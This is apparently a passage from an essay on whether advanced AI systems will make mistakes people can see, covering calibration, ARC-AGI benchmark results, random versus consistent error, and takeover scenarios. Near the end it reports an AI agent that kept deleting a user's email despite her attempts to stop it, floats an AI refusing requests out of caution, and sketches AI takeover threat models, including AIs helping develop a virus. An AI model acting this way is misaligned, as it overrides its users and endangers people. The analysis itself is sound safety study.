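An opponent accepted that an AI could correct its bias on almost any class of questions it chose to study. For example, if it were estimating how likely a patient with crushing chest pain is to test positive for heart damage, it could compare its estimates on old cases with the test results and adjust for the difference. But the opponent expected some biases to survive because the results are harder for the AI to obtain than for people, for instance if reading them takes good eyesight. People may also need fewer examples to spot an unusual type of case. And the AI may never have checked its estimates on a question that did not matter until recently.

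An AI can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident about an unusual type of case. Suppose it gives a 90% chance to each of 1,000 events and 900 of them happen. Fifty of the events share some feature, and only 25 of those happen, compared with 875 of the other 950, or 92%. Lowering its confidence in every forecast would make the forecasts worse overall. To correct the error, the AI has to find the shared feature, which a person might see at a glance.

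The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The first commenter agreed that a dangerous AI might predict badly where it had little data, and doubted only that it would be overconfident about everything. The opponent guessed that there was perhaps a 30% chance that the first dangerous AIs would be much worse than people at learning from their mistakes. But an AI can make visible mistakes without such a general weakness, since fortresses and rings are narrow weaknesses in otherwise excellent play.

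Practice requires suitable tasks, a way to score each attempt and somewhere to keep what was learned. AlphaZero improved at fortresses after Zahavy and colleagues had it play from fortress positions, but people had to choose those positions. The repairs to KataGo worked best against attacks it had already faced. Most of today's language models do not keep training while people use them, so to retain what they learn they depend on notes and whatever the surrounding software saves.

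The software that runs a model can discard what the model has learned. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games. The technology news site The Decoder attributes the low score to test software that discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI reported that the score tripled with two settings, one that kept the reasoning and another that summarised old material instead of cutting it off.

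Writing tools is a more promising remedy, and current models are already good at it. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind these games, also tested GPT-6 Astra with software that let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way. It then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

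Other developers have built this kind of checking into their systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system by Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati that can write a working model of a game and try to prove the model wrong before planning with it. Its score of 100% is self-reported and comes from the public demonstration games.

These games suit the remedy unusually well. According to OpenAI, each action returns a text representation of the screen, so a program can start from exact information. In Zhang and colleagues' maze, Claude's code had to read the paths from a picture, and it misread them. A tool can also be too specialised. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

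Referring answers to a person should work well for errors that people recognise at once, but the system has to identify which answers to refer. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and refers the 50 in which it has the lowest confidence. If 12 of the errors are among those 50, people can correct them. The other eight go uncorrected because the system had higher confidence in them. Referring every answer would let people catch those too, but they would have to check all of the system's work.

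### Who removes the errors people see

Developers also remove errors that their systems fail to notice. A reader of the online essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* expects people, and later AIs, to keep fixing failures to make the systems more useful, until the only failures left are ones that people cannot anticipate or fix.

Suppose a system makes 500 errors that people can see and 500 that they cannot. Developers remove 95% of the visible errors and, by luck or general improvement, 20% of the invisible ones. That leaves 25 visible errors and 400 invisible ones, so people can see only about 6% of what remains. This is probably the best argument that humans will not see most of an advanced AI's errors. The argument doesn't require the AI to be far more intelligent than people, because the imbalance arises from developers removing most of the errors they could see.

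But developers fix a mistake only if they think it's worth fixing. Stockfish's weakness with fortresses lasted for years partly because fixing it won few games. A participant in the overconfidence exchange doubted that AI companies would fix overconfidence just because it was easy to fix, since they had left other obvious problems alone.

### How fast known gaps have closed

ARC Prize builds its tests from tasks that are fairly easy for people and hard for AI systems. In ARC-AGI-2, each task shows how a hidden rule changes a few small grids of coloured squares, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. When the test launched in March 2025, the best reasoning systems had single-digit scores (ARC Prize, 2025).

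To check that people could do the tasks in its 2025 competition, the ARC Prize Foundation had between two and ten members of the public try each one, and at least two people solved each task, according to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But the average person scores 66%, according to Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, rules or stated goals, as ARC Prize (2026) explained at its launch on 25 March 2026. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes. Suppose that h is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and that an AI completes it in a actions. The AI then scores

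min(1, (h/a)²)

for the level. If it takes twice as many actions as the median person, it scores 0.25, and if it takes five times as many, it scores 0.04. Later levels count for more. An AI can therefore get a very low score by playing wastefully, even if it completes some levels.

The best scores on both tests rose very quickly:

| Test | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
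| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% (GPT-5.6) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | 100.00% (GPT-6.2) |

The scores for July and November 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The launch score comes from a revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* by Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026), which rescored the launch results. The launch announcement had given the best AI score as 0.26%. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

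Astra has two scores for September because ARC Prize tested it with two kinds of software. The standard software carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The alternative preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. Astra scored 96.7% with the alternative even at the setting with no extra reasoning, but 62.7% with the standard software at maximum effort. Much of its shortfall on the standard test therefore seems to have come from lost memory rather than an inability to work out the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both, and the results page doesn't show which one produced GPT-6.2's 100%.

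With the alternative software, Astra also took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to keep an advantage in efficiency, because even an AI that solved a game might need to explore far more than a person.

The tests are also lasting less time. Kamradt says the original ARC test, from 2019, lasted five years. AI reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 less than 16 months after its launch, and Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 just over five months after that test's launch. By the autumn of 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was no longer an example of AI failing at simple games, as it had been that spring.

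### Does closing every known gap leave none?

A test built around AI failures gives a distorted picture whether the AI scores low or high. Kamradt, quoted by Willison (2025), says that ARC Prize deliberately looks for tasks that are relatively easy for people and hard or impossible for AI. As with Zhang and colleagues' visual test, a score near zero is therefore little evidence of how common such gaps are. A later score of 100% shows that this gap has closed, but people may still know nothing about the gaps nobody has tested.

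Suppose a model lacks 50 of 1,000 simple abilities. Testers discover five of the gaps, and developers close them. Every published score is now perfect, but the other 45 gaps remain if the fixes were specific to those five. If the developers instead improved something general, such as memory, many of the 45 may have closed as well. The old tests can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to try the model on new tasks.

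Models that did well on one ARC Prize test often did poorly on the next. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, although the loss of its reasoning explains part of the difference. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

A good score can reflect a narrow ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes an even smaller network, with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public tasks in the original ARC test but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would expect it to handle everyday tasks. By contrast, the newest general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and above 97% on ARC-AGI-3.

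Testers would learn more about the remaining gaps by choosing tasks without knowing which ones models fail. If they picked 300 tasks at random from everything people find easy, and a model failed none of them, they could be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tasks was below about 1%, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The model could still fail up to about one in a hundred of these tasks, and an opponent could look for those failures. It is also unclear how to draw a random sample of everything people find easy.

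The difficulty of finding new gaps between people and AI is some evidence that greater capability removes visible mistakes. Kamradt defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point when nobody can come up with problems that people can solve and AI can't. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, which are not tasks that most people find easy. Perhaps it is running out of puzzles that are easy for people but defeat the best models. But ARC Prize has mainly looked at small puzzles on a screen, and it acknowledges that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

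Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that François Chollet, who created the original test, would regard a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores as real progress towards AGI. The rise came within months, and ARC Prize says it represents progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI. That seems right, because the scores are a good reason not to predict that any particular simple failure will last, but much weaker evidence that no simple failures remain.

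### Harder tasks and new failures

A system could master every task that people now give it and still fail often, because people would give it harder ones. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025) argues that more intelligence doesn't end this process. The paper distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do something, and argues that people and machines mostly learn how to do things by trying and failing. Books can reduce the number of failures, but someone had to try things before anyone could write the books. If a superintelligence attempts something radically new, it will have no earlier attempts to learn from.

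The total error rate depends on which tasks the system attempts. Suppose an early system does 900 routine tasks with 1% failures and 100 difficult tasks with 30% failures, for 39 failures in all. A better system fails at 0.1% of the routine tasks and 3% of the difficult ones. If its users give it the same work, it fails about four times. If they replace the 900 routine tasks with new ones that it fails 10% of the time, it fails 93 times.

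One reader replied that existing data may contain far more know-how than people realise, so an AI could work out how to do unprecedented things with little experiment. The reader imagined a problem that a person could solve if they had 1,000 years to think and could then try 100 plans at once, with only one needing to succeed. If each plan had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. But if all the plans relied on the same mistaken assumption, trying 100 of them would help very little.

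Another reader thought mistakes would almost disappear at extreme levels of intelligence, because a superintelligence could simulate the world from its parts. It would model atoms to simulate molecules, molecules to simulate cells, and so on up to human societies. Since every atom of a given kind follows the same laws, this needs less data than a separate model of each larger thing. The reader made an exception for even smarter AIs, which nobody can simulate without in effect building them.

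Greater capability might remove many errors about chemistry, but knowing the laws of chemistry is not enough to predict a particular event. A simulator also needs to know the starting conditions. For example, two people with the same kinds of cells can have very different memories and plans. The simulator must also simplify at every level to save computation, and it may leave out something important.

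The essay gives a good reason to expect failures but a weaker reason to expect visible mistakes. Even if people can't recognise the errors, as its author expects, they may still see that something has gone wrong. A person who couldn't design a reactor can tell that it has exploded, though not which decision caused the explosion or whether a better designer could have prevented it. People would be most likely to foresee errors on tasks they can do themselves, which the system would already have mastered.

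### Consistent errors and random slips

An error is easier to foresee if the system makes it every time. Suppose a system answers the same question many times, with A standing for its answer and t for the truth. Its average squared error has two parts:

E[(A − t)²] = (E[A] − t)² + Var(A)

The term (E[A] − t)² is the squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the truth. Var(A) is the variance, which measures how much the answers scatter around their average.

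If the truth is 10 and the system always answers 12, the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 0. If it answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time, the squared bias is 0 and the variance is 4. The average squared error is 4 in both cases, but in the second, nobody can predict whether the next answer will be too high or too low. Anyone who knows the truth can still see that the answer is wrong. Asking twice can also expose the error, since the two answers will differ half the time.

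*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of AI models' error is random. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on each task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about risky behaviour, and software repairs. For the repairs, the study recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed, to distinguish a model that always failed the same test from one that failed different tests each time.

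Hägele and colleagues found that when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error was random. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more scattered. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the scatter, since a model may reason for longer when it is already unsure.

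Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, the random share of their error fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest ones was noisy. The random share can rise even when random error falls. If the squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and the variance, which is the random error, falls from 2 to 1, the total error drops from 10 to 2, but the random share rises from 20% to 50%.

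Hägele and colleagues conclude that making models larger is unlikely by itself to remove random errors. They expect the failures of future AIs to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The models they tested date from 2025, and none was superhuman in general, so the results are only weak evidence about how a superintelligence would fail.

Random slips may also be easier to remove than consistent errors. If a model is right 90% of the time in independent attempts at a yes-or-no question, the majority answer from five attempts will be right about 99.1% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that combining attempts reduced the random share of the error. Voting doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time, and for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file, an agent has to take the vote before it acts.

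### What a visible mistake implies about danger

An AI can be dangerous even if people can see some of its errors. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that an AI that outdid people at everything except ARC-AGI-2 tasks could still take over the world. Models have since closed most of that gap, but the argument applies to any weakness that has little effect on a conflict. For example, strong chess players know about Stockfish's weakness with fortresses but still lose to it, because they can seldom reach one.

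The ring attack on KataGo shows that a single weakness can also be decisive. But Pelrine could study games that KataGo had already lost, and losing did him no harm while he learned the method. People in a conflict with a dangerous AI might have no such record and only one attempt. A visible mistake would help them only if they could cause it or at least be ready when it happened.

When a reader found *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* reassuring, its author replied that fallibility makes a superintelligence more dangerous, because it might destroy people by accident as well as on purpose. The author also thought that an AI that knew it could make self-destructive errors might become cautious and refuse some requests.

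Kendiukhov (2026) argues in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* that even a recognisably dangerous AI might take over because people respond badly. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He says most stories about AI takeover feature a brilliant AI because their writers assume humanity will defend itself reasonably well. He thinks an AI only slightly above human level in the relevant fields could succeed.

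Several of his examples are errors anyone could have recognised. At OpenAI, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward in a training run. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email, and it started deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it. She had to run to her computer to shut it down.

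In some of the futures that Kendiukhov imagines, people fail to act on what they can already see, so nobody needs to detect a hidden mistake. In one, AIs and human sympathisers slowly develop a dangerous virus and describe some of the work in public. The people who worry about it can't intervene, and the people who can are busy or don't believe the danger is real. In others, a government orders a company to turn off its safety measures, or companies reject a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%.

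A commenter objected that AIs of this kind would be much less likely to kill everyone. AI research depends on chip factories, laboratories and working computer networks, so a clumsy disaster might destroy those first and halt AI development while many people were still alive. Another commenter hoped for a severe near miss that would make organisations more careful, and someone suggested in reply that most futures in which humanity survives include something like that.
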